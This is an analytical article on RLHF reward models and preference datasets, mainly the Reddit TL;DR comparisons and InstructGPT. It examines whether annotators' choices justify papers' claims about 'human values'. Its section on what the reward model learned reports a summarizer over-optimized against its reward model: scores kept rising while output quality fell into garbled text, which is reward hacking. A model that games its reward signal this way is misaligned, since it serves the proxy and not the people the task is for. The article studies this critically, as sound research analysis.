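# Preference datasets and claims about human values in AI alignment papers

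## What a reward model learns, and what it takes to call that human values

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between pieces of text. Paid workers, called annotators, read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to those picks, then train the language model to write answers that score highly on it. Papers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, often describe the outcome in broad terms. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, begin by calling RLHF the dominant paradigm for aligning language models "with human values", and cite two works for this, including *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022).

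Ouyang and colleagues, who built the InstructGPT models at OpenAI, had claimed less. Their labels came from about 40 contractors, and they wrote that their procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the labelers and the researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. Ghafouri and colleagues later question whether annotators' answers are preferences at all, so their opening line is more a stock phrase of the field than a position of their own. Still, a reader who stopped at that line would come away with a claim that Ouyang and colleagues explicitly did not make. Whether anything could justify the claim depends on what annotators' choices record and how those choices are then used.

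### From a choice to a score

Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of an online course on RLHF, gives a small example. The request is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes it to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first, and the request, the chosen answer and the rejected answer become one record in the dataset.

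Many interfaces ask annotators for more than a choice between two answers. Some early ones used an eight-point scale, with no option for a tie, to record how much better one answer was. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per request. Before training, developers usually reduce each judgment to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards most of this detail. As Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, "chosen" only means better than the alternative on the screen, so both answers may be wrong.

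Before the method was applied to text, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A backflip is easy to recognise but awkward to write down as a formula, and judging one did not require asking whose values it expressed.

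For language, engineers usually build the reward model out of an existing language model, replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Given a request *x* and an answer *y*, it returns a score *r*(*x*, *y*). A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ chosen over } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

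Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the first answer scores 1 point higher than the second, the predicted chance that an annotator chooses the first is 1/(1 + *e*^(−1)), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance of one beating the other.

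To fit the model, engineers adjust its parameters so as to lower the average of the following loss over all the records, where *y*_c is the chosen answer and *y*_r the rejected one:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

A reward model's loss on a record is 0.31 if it scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer 1 point below.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 points to the score of every answer to a given request would change no prediction. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether both answers to a request are good or both are poor. The formula also assumes, for convenience, that people judge answers on one underlying scale with some random error. Christiano and colleagues had to allow for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people keep making mistakes even when one option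 is far better. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation and "not a law of nature". *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (October 2026) still describes it as the typical way to fit a reward model.

### Training against the score

Once the reward model exists, the language model writes answers to a stream of requests, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, maximised this quantity:

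$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

In the second term, π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the score of an answer that the model is now much more likely to produce than before. It is partly meant to stop the model from drifting towards text unlike anything the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores may mean little. This matters because no person judges the answers at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the reward model extrapolated every score from earlier human choices.

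Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and tested it on tasks that included summarization. DPO trains the language model directly on the same records of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Training makes chosen answers more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss has the Bradley-Terry form with β log(π/π₀) in place of the score, where π and π₀ are an answer's probabilities under the trained model and the frozen copy.

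### When annotators disagree

A reward model normally receives the request and the answer, but no information about who judged them. When annotators disagree, their choices merge into a single rate. Suppose annotators choose between two answers, X and Y. Group A supplies 80% of the labels and chooses X 90% of the time. Group B supplies the other 20% and chooses X 20% of the time. The pooled rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals this rate, so the fitted reward gap between X and Y is the log odds, ln(0.76/0.24).

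| Labels used | Rate at which X wins | Fitted score gap, X minus Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group A alone | 90% | 2.20 |
| Group B alone | 20% | −1.39 |
| Both groups pooled | 76% | 1.15 |

The pooled score understates how consistently group A chooses X and has the wrong sign for group B. It also differs from the average of the two groups' gaps weighted by their share of the labels, which would be 1.48. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards X for everyone, including people who reject X four times in five.

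No one can recover the two groups from the pooled picks either, because a single group whose members each choose X 76% of the time would produce the same data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning methods, restates a formal version of this result: pairwise choices alone cannot identify the hidden types of annotator behind a dataset, and rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

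Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, a reward model fitted to pooled preferences ranks answers by Borda count, the average rate at which an answer wins against the alternatives. A win rate doesn't measure how much is at stake for each person. Their example is a chatbot that helps students with college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of customers gain one unit of benefit from the other content and 20% gain ten units from the grant information. Showing the grant information gives an average benefit of 2 units per customer, against 0.8 for the other content. But it wins only 20% of the comparisons,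 so the reward model ranks it lower.

Pooled preferences sometimes have no consistent ranking. For example, three groups of equal size might rank three answers X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. In the pooled data, X then beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each two times in three. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use pooled rates like these to show that no set of scores can fit all three comparisons. The score differences between X and Y, Y and Z, and Z and X must add up to zero, but the fitted log odds add up to about 2.08. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair even though each person has a firm ranking.

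### Preferences, judgments under instructions, and values

Even when annotators agree, their picks could express a preference, a judgment under instructions, or a value. A preference is what someone would rather have. A judgment under instructions is a decision about which option better meets someone else's standard. A value is a person's own lasting standard for what matters or what is right, and it affects many choices. The annotator in the sky example may enjoy the breezier answer, mark the one about scattering as better because the guidelines ask for precision, and care about honesty in every part of life. The record contains only the pick, which would look the same if the annotator had simply liked the answer about scattering.

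The technical meaning of "value" adds to the confusion. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out that a "value" in reinforcement learning is a numerical estimate of future reward, whereas a human value usually means a moral or ethical principle. They also ask whether professional crowdworkers who are told to apply a set of preferences follow those instructions or their own values. In the summarization work, labelers were supposed to follow the instructions. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary "according to our judgments" and hired labelers because they could not do enough comparisons themselves.

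In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension model, they stand in for the designers, who may overrule them whenever they think the annotators got it wrong. In the evidence model, annotators help establish facts, including facts about what a community believes. In the authority model, they have standing to decide how the system should behave. The wording of a question tends to favor one of these roles. Asking which answer best fits company policy suggests extension, asking whether most people would find an answer offensive suggests evidence, and asking whether the system should be able to produce it suggests authority. On Coyne's account, a lone annotator has no such authority. It would take a random or representative group, and designers who agreed to be bound by the group's decisions.

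Under extension, a high rate of agreement among annotators shows that their training worked, but it is weak evidence about what anybody values. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the factors in the single score, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the on-screen interface.

### The four inferences

Saying that a reward model has learned "human values" requires four inferences: that the model reflects the preferences in its labels, that the annotators' preferences represent those of people in general, that preferences on this task extend to other conduct, and that choices reveal values. These inferences need different kinds of evidence.

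The claim that a reward model represents its labels is the easiest to check. Researchers hold back some comparisons and count how often the model gives the higher score to the answer the annotator chose. In one InstructGPT experiment, it did so 72.4% of the time for labelers whose other choices had been used in training. Random guessing would get 50%, and the labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better. But accuracy alone does not show that everything in the score comes from the labels. Christian (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, reports that reward models built on different language models give higher scores to different kinds of value-laden words, even when the preference data and training process are identical.

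Extending the result to people in general requires labels from a representative sample of the population the claim names. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labelers whose choices were not used in training, accuracy fell only slightly, to 69.6%. This suggests that the models generalize to other contractors on the same team, but it is little evidence about anyone else. Other pools of labelers can differ more. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined comparisons on which crowdworkers all agreed with each other and screened experts did too, and found that the two pools chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared seven reward models' scores on opinion-survey questions with the answers of 60 demographic groups, and found that the models consistently matched some groups better than others.

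A claim about how a model behaves beyond its original task needs transfer tests on new requests and new kinds of output. Stiennon and colleagues trained models on summaries of Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles, where their summaries were close in quality to the reference summaries. This result supports a claim about summaries, but it gives no reason to expect good medical advice or careful handling of someone's email. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out the assumptions under which a reward model would generalise reliably and contrasts them with common ways of collecting preference data.

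Inferring values from choices requires evidence about the annotators' minds, which one-off comparisons do not provide. Ghafouri and colleagues list the usual signs of a genuine preference: it holds over time, survives a rewording of the question, predicts what the person does and fits with related attitudes. Survey researchers have long known that some answers fail such tests because people give them on the spot without holding a settled view, and they call these answers non-attitudes. Testing for them requires asking the same annotators the same thing again, in different words and on different days. Consistent answers would still not be enough, because one annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" while another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", and the two would then be judging different qualities. A consistent choice may also reflect a well-learned guideline or a mere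 taste, and philosophers dispute whether even a settled preference of one's own amounts to a value.

Evidence for one inference doesn't establish the others. A reward model could reproduce its annotators' choices perfectly even if those annotators were unlike everyone else. Slippage is a move from a narrow description of the data to a broader claim without evidence for the inferences between them. The broader claim may still be true, and the slippage may be unintentional. Yang's introduction describes reward models as giving signals that reflect human values, but the paper's experiments show that they match some groups better than others. In the citation to InstructGPT, the phrase "human values" extends the claim both to people in general and to values, but the cited paper provides no evidence for either extension.

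## The TL;DR dataset: comparing summaries of Reddit posts

Reddit users who write long posts often add a short summary marked TL;DR, for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI drew on an existing public collection of about 3 million such posts to test learning from human comparisons. Summarization suited the test because automatic measures of summary quality were poor, and because a made-up fact in a summary is fairly harmless and easy to spot. Later papers, including the one that introduced DPO, have used the resulting data as a benchmark.

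### Posts, annotators and instructions

The researchers removed duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader could follow, and dropped posts on some subjects, such as suicide and graphic sex. They also kept only posts whose own summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (very roughly 18 to 36 English words), to reduce the effect of length on judgments of quality. This left 123,169 posts, of which about two thirds concern relationships and 54% come from a single forum, r/relationships.

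The released data contain 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries of the same post. In just over 40% of them, the Reddit user who wrote the post also wrote one of the summaries. In the rest, language models wrote both.

The annotators came from Upwork, a freelancing site, and from two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. When OpenAI announced the work in 2020, it said there were about 80 of them. They began with paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and after some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had picked and why. The researchers kept the people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. The researchers then answered annotators' questions in a chat room, held video calls about disagreements, checked annotators' choices against their own from time to time, and dismissed the weakest performers.

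Before reading the post, annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

The annotators' instructions listed six qualities, with more weight on those near the top: essence (how well the summary represents the post), clarity, accuracy, purpose (whether the summary does the same job as the post), concision and a style that matches the original. The instructions gave no firm rules for trading one quality against another. Annotators would learn that "through practice and feedback on our website", so part of the standard was available to them only through the researchers' corrections.

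One hard case involved a woman who dreaded shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and was also struggling to organise her bridesmaids. The first summary covered both worries, but it included doubts about trying on dresses that she had not quite expressed. The second was accurate but missed most of the post, mentioning only that she expected to cry and offend her future mother-in-law. The instructions rank essence above accuracy, which favours the first summary, yet only four annotators chose it and three chose the second. They disagreed about how to weigh coverage against precision in a very short text, and it would be a stretch to call either position a value.

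Twenty-one annotators answered an optional, anonymous survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and 5% each were from South Africa, Serbia, Britain, Turkey and India, which fits nine Americans, six Filipinos and one person from each other country. About 62% were women, 85% had a university degree and nobody was 60 or older. If about 80 people worked on the project, roughly three quarters didn't answer the survey, and those who did may differ from the rest.

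### Why "according to our judgments" is accurate

Stiennon and colleagues aimed to produce summaries of under 48 tokens that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They considered a summary good if it faithfully conveyed the post to someone who would read only the summary. They thus specified whose standard counts, the kind of text and the criterion.

The standard is the researchers' own, so the claim does not depend on the annotators being typical of anyone, or even on their liking the summaries they picked. The high share of Americans and Filipinos in the survey therefore doesn't weaken it. This is Coyne's extension model. The claim is true only if the annotators' choices match the researchers' and the reward model reproduces the annotators' choices, both of which the researchers measured.

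OpenAI was equally careful in its announcement, saying that the method can optimize for a behavior somebody has already defined but is "not a method for determining what the desired model behavior should be".

### What the agreement rates mean

Annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points), so the two rates could easily be equal. Both come from pairs of summaries written by one small model, because the researchers had labelled more of those than of any other kind. The 72% agreement between annotators comes from the training data as a whole, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two rates.

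| Judges | Pairs from the small model | All training data |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator and researcher | 77% | 73% |
| Researcher and researcher | 73% | not reported |
| Annotator and annotator | 69% | 72% |

In both columns, annotators agree with researchers at least as often as they agree with each other. This is decent evidence that the annotators could stand in for the researchers on this task.

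The standard they were applying was still loose. Researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, about 80% of the easiest, and about 95% of those they had discussed together. Discussion may have helped them catch mistakes, or it may have created a consensus that nobody held beforehand.

A small calculation helps with the 72%. Suppose that every comparison has a more popular answer, and that each judge independently picks it with probability *p*. Two judges then agree with probability

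$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which equals 0.72 when *p* is about 0.83. A majority vote of three such judges would pick the popular answer 92% of the time, and would agree with one further judge 78% of the time. When the researchers actually took the most common choice of three annotators, agreement with their own choices rose from 72% to 77%. So the disagreements look much like independent scatter around a shared answer.

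The minority choices aren't necessarily mistakes. The calculation gives the same result if 17% of people, a different 17% for each comparison, sincerely think the other summary is better. The researchers usually collected only one label per comparison, so most of the data can't be used to tell a slip from a difference of opinion.

### The mismatch that the new procedure removed

The close supervision responded to an earlier failure. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had trained summarizers on Reddit posts and on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, using up to 60,000 human labels for each. Workers supplied by Scale picked the best of four summaries. They were given about 100 worked examples and a few lines of instructions, which described a good summary as one that is useful, gets the important points right and makes sense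 on its own, and a bad one as adding information that isn't in the text.

The resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. The annotators nevertheless preferred the copied summaries to the human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on Reddit and 84% to 16% on news. This worried Ziegler and colleagues. They had told the annotators to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is very quick to check. They concluded that the annotators had judged the summaries by a different standard from the one the researchers intended.

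The agreement rates also suggest that the annotators may well have been following a standard of their own. On Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time and the annotators with each other 46% of the time, but a researcher and an annotator agreed only 38% of the time. (The running text gives 46% for this last pairing, apparently by mistake.) With four options, random guessing would produce 25% agreement. The margin of error on the 38% is 5 points, so this evidence is only suggestive. By 2020, however, annotators agreed with researchers more often than with each other on the small model's summaries.

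The new procedure achieved this by getting the annotators to adopt the researchers' view, not by finding out what people in general want from a summary. The 2019 choices were also made by humans, and if "human preferences" meant whatever people pick when asked, the earlier data would qualify equally well. One could fairly reply that a shortcut taken to save time is hardly a preference about summaries. But that reply requires someone to decide which choices count, and in this case the researchers did.

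Criticism of the earlier annotators may also have been too harsh, at least on news. In 2019, annotators preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary 89% of the time, which Ziegler and colleagues counted as part of the mismatch. The carefully trained annotators of 2020 had the same preference, rating the opening sentences 6.23 out of 7 on average and the reference summaries 5.54. Stiennon and colleagues then examined 20 cases with an especially large gap. Thirteen of the reference summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information not in the article. They concluded that the annotators had been reasonable.

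In their 2019 paper, Ziegler and colleagues also call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it, because success then shows only that the model fits their judgments. Stiennon and colleagues also relied on their own annotators for their main results, including the finding that these annotators preferred the larger model's summaries to the Reddit users' own about 70% of the time. As a safeguard, they kept comparing the annotators' judgments with those of researchers, and the two groups agreed 73% of the time on those evaluations.

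### What the reward model learned

The larger of the two main reward models, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with an annotator about 70% of the time when comparing Reddit summaries written by models trained without human feedback. Annotators agreed with each other about as often. The model could also detect small changes in meaning. When the researchers swapped people's roles in a summary, it preferred the original 97% of the time.

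Although the reward model had learned only from comparisons of Reddit summaries, it agreed with annotators on 66.5% of comparisons of news summaries, close to the 66.9% agreement between annotators. Always choosing the longer summary would have agreed with them 62.4% of the time, so the model's advantage over that rule was only about 4 points. The advantage was larger when measured against the pooled judgment of three or more annotators, which the model matched 80% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the length rule. Those figures have margins of error of 6 to 8 points, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model had learned something about summaries besides their length.

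Length was still a problem, because the reward model learned the annotators' preference for longer summaries and exaggerated it. The researchers asked annotators to improve summaries with minimal edits, then had other people compare the versions. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 76.2% and 66.0%.) When the edit made it longer, the model preferred it about as often as people did. The trained language models' summaries also drifted to the maximum length allowed. Controlling for length reduced the preference for the larger model's summaries over the Reddit users' own from about 70% to 65%.

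Another test used posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and are not asking for advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of the reference summaries. The smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored the version with the irrelevant question higher about two times in three, while the larger one scored the original higher about three times in four. The smaller model probably learned to favor the question because so many of the training posts ask for relationship advice.

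The most serious failure appeared when the researchers optimized a language model too heavily for the reward model's score. They trained several versions against an earlier reward model, varying the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a little optimization, annotators liked the summaries better. With more, quality fell while the predicted scores kept rising, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the annotators' choices. For a Reddit post asking whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics, the over-trained model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a plea for help.

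No annotator had asked for that, and the penalty exists to prevent it. The final models stayed much closer to their starting point. Optimizing ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, failed sooner and peaked at lower quality, so the reward model was the better target. But even as a predictor of the annotators' labels, the reward model was reliable only for text similar to what they had judged.

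### From "our judgments" to "human values"

In their discussion of broader impacts, Stiennon and colleagues say their motivation is to align machine learning with "the designer's preferences". This is still close to what they did. Using the phrase to describe their reward model would require assuming that the model reflects its labels. It would also require assuming that preferences about summaries extend to other conduct, because the phrase covers machine learning in general. They make no claim here about people at large or about values.

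The paper then uses broader wording. It says that learning human preferences directly may make applications such as video recommendation "more aligned with human well-being", and that in the long term the techniques are promising steps towards "better aligning them with what humans care about". These phrases refer to humans in general rather than the designer. Applying them to the TL;DR reward model would require all four inferences, including the two that "the designer's preferences" avoided: that these annotators represent people in general, and that choices reveal values. A claim about well-being would need a further argument, since people often prefer things that are bad for them.

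The sentences hardly count as slippage, however, because they express hedged hopes for using the technique with other data on other tasks. A few lines later, the researchers warn that their labels should probably not be the gold standard where people disagree about how a model should behave. In those cases, they write, members of the affected groups should help define good behavior and be hired as labelers.

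*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) links the dataset, rather than the technique, to human values. This Anthropic paper introduced the HH-RLHF dataset, whose annotators agreed with researchers less often than OpenAI's had. In a passage urging other laboratories to share data, Bai and colleagues list the TL;DR work, along with an ethics benchmark, among resources "relevant to aligning AI with human values".

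Elsewhere in the paper, Bai and colleagues treat the same comparisons differently, using them to test whether alignment training interferes with a "specialized skill", in this case summarization. Large reward models trained on a mixture of the TL;DR data and Anthropic's own did equally well on both. This shows that a model can learn the two together, but it is not evidence that judging summaries teaches a model anything about being helpful or harmless. To make the formats match, they placed each Reddit post inside a request to summarize "this article", which hid the fact that the text was a Reddit post.

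If the description literally means that the comparisons carry information about human values, it assumes all four inferences. Stiennon and colleagues had supplied good evidence for the first, within the limits that over-optimization exposed, and for a small part of the third, from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news. They offered no evidence for the steps to people in general or to values, because their own claim did not depend on them.

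"Relevant to" can also have a weaker meaning. Bai and colleagues say that they studied "technical alignment", meaning whether certain techniques can make models more helpful and harmless, and that they avoided the question of how deployed models ought to behave. A public dataset that helps people develop such techniques is relevant to human values in this weaker sense, and calling it relevant in this sense requires none of the four inferences. But this sense is broad enough to include the 2017 comparisons of simulated backflips.

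## InstructGPT: a paper that named the people it aligned to

In 2022 OpenAI extended much the same method from summarizing Reddit posts to almost anything its customers might type. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word of internet text. They trained it to imitate answers that annotators had written, then applied RLHF. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's answers 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

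### The annotators and the prompts

OpenAI hired the roughly 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Some prompts would touch on sensitive subjects, so the researchers wanted people who were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked answers by quality and wrote their own replies to delicate requests. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and graded the replies. They looked for about 75% agreement and a grade of 6 out of 7, but treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively. They could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive text.

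This test didn't quite fit its purpose. Coyne uses "extension" for cases where annotators stand in for the designers, and treats checking annotators against the designers' own labels as a clear sign of it. A candidate who saw an insult where the researchers saw none would have scored lower, even if the people insulted would have agreed with the candidate.

Nineteen annotators answered a voluntary survey. The reported percentages imply that 18 of them gave a nationality: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, and 17 had a university degree. Ouyang and colleagues describe the annotators as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. That may be true of where they lived, but only seven of the 18 were American or Filipino, and Bangladesh is in South Asia rather than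 Southeast Asia.

The training set for the reward model contained 33,207 prompts. Customers wrote four fifths of them while using an earlier InstructGPT model in the Playground, OpenAI's web interface for trying out its models, and annotators wrote the rest. But annotators wrote 89% of the prompts for the example answers used in the first stage of training. At least 96% of the data was in English.

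Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for new text, such as a story or an advertisement. About 8% of the reward model's training prompts asked for opinionated content, and only 1.1% asked for a moral judgment. Values can still affect how someone ranks replies to other requests, such as a request for an insult. But most of this data is about whether a story, list or answer was what the customer wanted.

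Annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The researchers also hired a second group from the same two companies without screening them, and did not train on their choices. These held-out annotators agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The paper does not explain the difference, and the two groups may have judged different comparisons, but annotators evidently did not need to be screened to agree this often. All 19 survey respondents said the instructions were clear about what to do, so confusion about the task probably wasn't the main source of disagreement.

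The held-out annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original annotators did. Ouyang and colleagues call this experiment preliminary and say it did not test broader groups of users.

### One order of priorities for training, another for testing

The researchers asked annotators to infer what each prompt's writer wanted and to skip prompts that were too unclear. Annotators couldn't see who the writer was or what the answer was for, so their rankings, made under OpenAI's guidelines, were partly guesses about the writer's intentions.

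Those guidelines changed during the project. While labelling the training data, annotators had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". An answer could still rank higher if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, annotators were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task.

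Ouyang and colleagues left harmlessness until later because putting it first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. Which requests it should refuse would depend on the application, and the model might also start refusing innocent requests.

Suppose a customer asks for a cruel joke about some group of people, and the annotator sees one answer that supplies the joke and another that declines. The training guidelines favour the joke, but the evaluation guidelines probably favour the refusal. An annotator could follow both faithfully without changing their mind about cruelty, so neither choice would be good evidence of what that annotator values. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many rankings would have changed under the evaluation guidelines.

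The reward model learned from labels made under the first order of priorities. The researchers say that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they tend to follow a user's instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

A smaller instruction also seems to have had an effect. The researchers told annotators to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about what one doesn't know, and suspect that this made the model hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately, a view that the annotators themselves are unlikely to have held.

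### Whom the model is aligned to

In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues note that researchers often refer to "human preferences" or "human values". They describe their own target as the preferences of a set of labelers, influenced by the instructions the labelers received, who gave those instructions, and the labelers' being paid for the work. They then discuss which people had a part in the result and which did not.

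The annotators wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. The researchers decided what "better" meant by writing the guidelines and settling hard cases in a chat room, and Ouyang and colleagues add that this meant OpenAI as an organisation was represented too. Customers influenced the model by supplying most of the prompts it practised on, but they never marked an answer as good or bad. Their interests could also conflict with those of their own users. The paper gives the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible.

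Nobody consulted the other people who use language models or are affected by them. The customers were a poor substitute for these people. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards people in the company's networks.

Ouyang and colleagues say they are not claiming that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. Their goal was to show that the technique can align a model to a specific reference group for a specific application. They don't think wider consultation would be enough, because no single system can satisfy everyone's preferences at once. Their suggestions include training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, and giving more weight to annotators from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group.

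The introduction summarizes this in one sentence, which limits the result to a specific group's stated preferences "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The paper therefore does not make two of the four inferences, the one to people in general and the one to values.

Even "stated preferences" slightly overstates what the data captured, because annotators were often judging what somebody else wanted. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say that they align to "the inferred user intention", which is closer to the annotators' task. They also make a cautious claim about transfer to other tasks. InstructGPT could write a story in French and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its training data. They support this claim with hand-picked prompts and don't measure how often the model succeeded.

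### Where the limit appears and where it drops out

The InstructGPT paper's disclaimer about whose preferences the model was aligned to appears in the third paragraph of the introduction, not in the abstract. The title claims only that models will follow instructions. The abstract begins with "user intent" and ends with "human intent", and it reports that InstructGPT won "human evaluations" without mentioning that the judges were mostly the contractors who had trained it.

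OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of the models, has a similar structure. Its middle section, "Generalizing to broader preferences", lists the labelers, researchers and customers as influences, and says that these do not guarantee alignment with "the preferences of any broader group". It also notes that the model is biased towards the cultural values of English speakers. The first and last sections do not include these qualifications.

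| Place | What the model follows or matches | Whose preferences trained it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, title | Instructions | Not stated |
| Paper, abstract | "User intent", then "human intent" | Not stated |
| Paper, introduction | "Stated preferences" | Mostly annotators and researchers |
| Announcement, first sentence | "User intentions" | Not stated |
| Announcement, middle | Preferences | Annotators and researchers, with some influence from customers |
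| Announcement, closing section | "Human intentions" | Not stated |

"Human intent" is broader than the data but still more modest than "human values". A model can do what someone intends without sharing or even representing that person's values, as the cruel joke shows. Neither the paper nor the announcement says InstructGPT captures human values.

The version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, spends less space on this limit. Ouyang and colleagues kept the disclaimer in the introduction, along with a remark that their annotators were clearly not representative of the people affected. But they moved to an appendix the discussion of whom they were aligning to, probably to save space, and the main text no longer mentions the two orders of priorities. Anyone who reads only the main text learns that the result is limited, but not much about why.

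### How a citation loses the disclaimer

Three papers from 2026 connect InstructGPT with human values, each in a different way. Ghafouri and colleagues call RLHF the dominant paradigm for aligning models "with human values" and cite InstructGPT at the end of the sentence, so a reader can't tell which part the citation supports. It may support only the claim that the method is dominant, with "human values" describing the aim. Even then, the aim differs from the one Ouyang and colleagues stated, which was to make models act in accordance with users' intentions.

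Ghafouri and colleagues later cite the same paper accurately for the stages of RLHF training. An opening sentence about the state of a field probably gets less scrutiny than a paper's main claims.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) wrote a survey for statisticians that shares its main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with Lambert's textbook. They credit the training pipeline to Ouyang and colleagues and say it produces answers that "better align with human preferences". Shortly afterwards, they call it the standard framework for aligning language models "with human values". They offer no evidence for the change from preferences to values, and their introduction describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and varied. A statistician new to the subject would have little reason to suspect that Ouyang and colleagues had rejected alignment with "human values" as a description of their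 own result.

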